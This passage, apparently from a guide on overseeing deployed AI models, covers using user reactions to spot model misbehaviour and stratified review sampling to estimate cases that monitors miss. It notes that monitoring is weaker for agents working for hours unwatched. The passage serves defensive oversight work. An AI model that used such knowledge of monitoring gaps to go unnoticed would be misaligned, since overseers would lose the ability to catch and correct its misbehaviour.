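People's responses to the model are another source of evidence. In January 2026, OpenAI described using reasoning models to find misbehaviour from users' reactions, even when the users had not noticed a problem. This can reveal failures that no existing monitor targets, but it is less useful for an agent that works for hours without a user watching.

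A random sample of all traffic may include too few conversations from a new or uncommon configuration to estimate its rate of real cases precisely. Suppose only 1,000 of the 100,000 unflagged conversations use a new scaffold, so a 5% sample would contain about 50 of them. Even if reviewers found no real cases in those 50, the rate could be as high as about 6%, or 58 cases among the 1,000.

An operator can deal with this by reviewing a larger share of conversations from the new scaffold. The estimate then has to account for the different sampling rates:

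estimated missed cases = Σ_c x_c / f_c

Here x_c is the number of real cases that reviewers find in configuration c, and f_c is the share of unflagged conversations in that configuration that they review. If they review 50% of unflagged conversations with the new scaffold and 5% of the rest, each case they find with the new scaffold counts as two, and each case they find elsewhere counts as 20.
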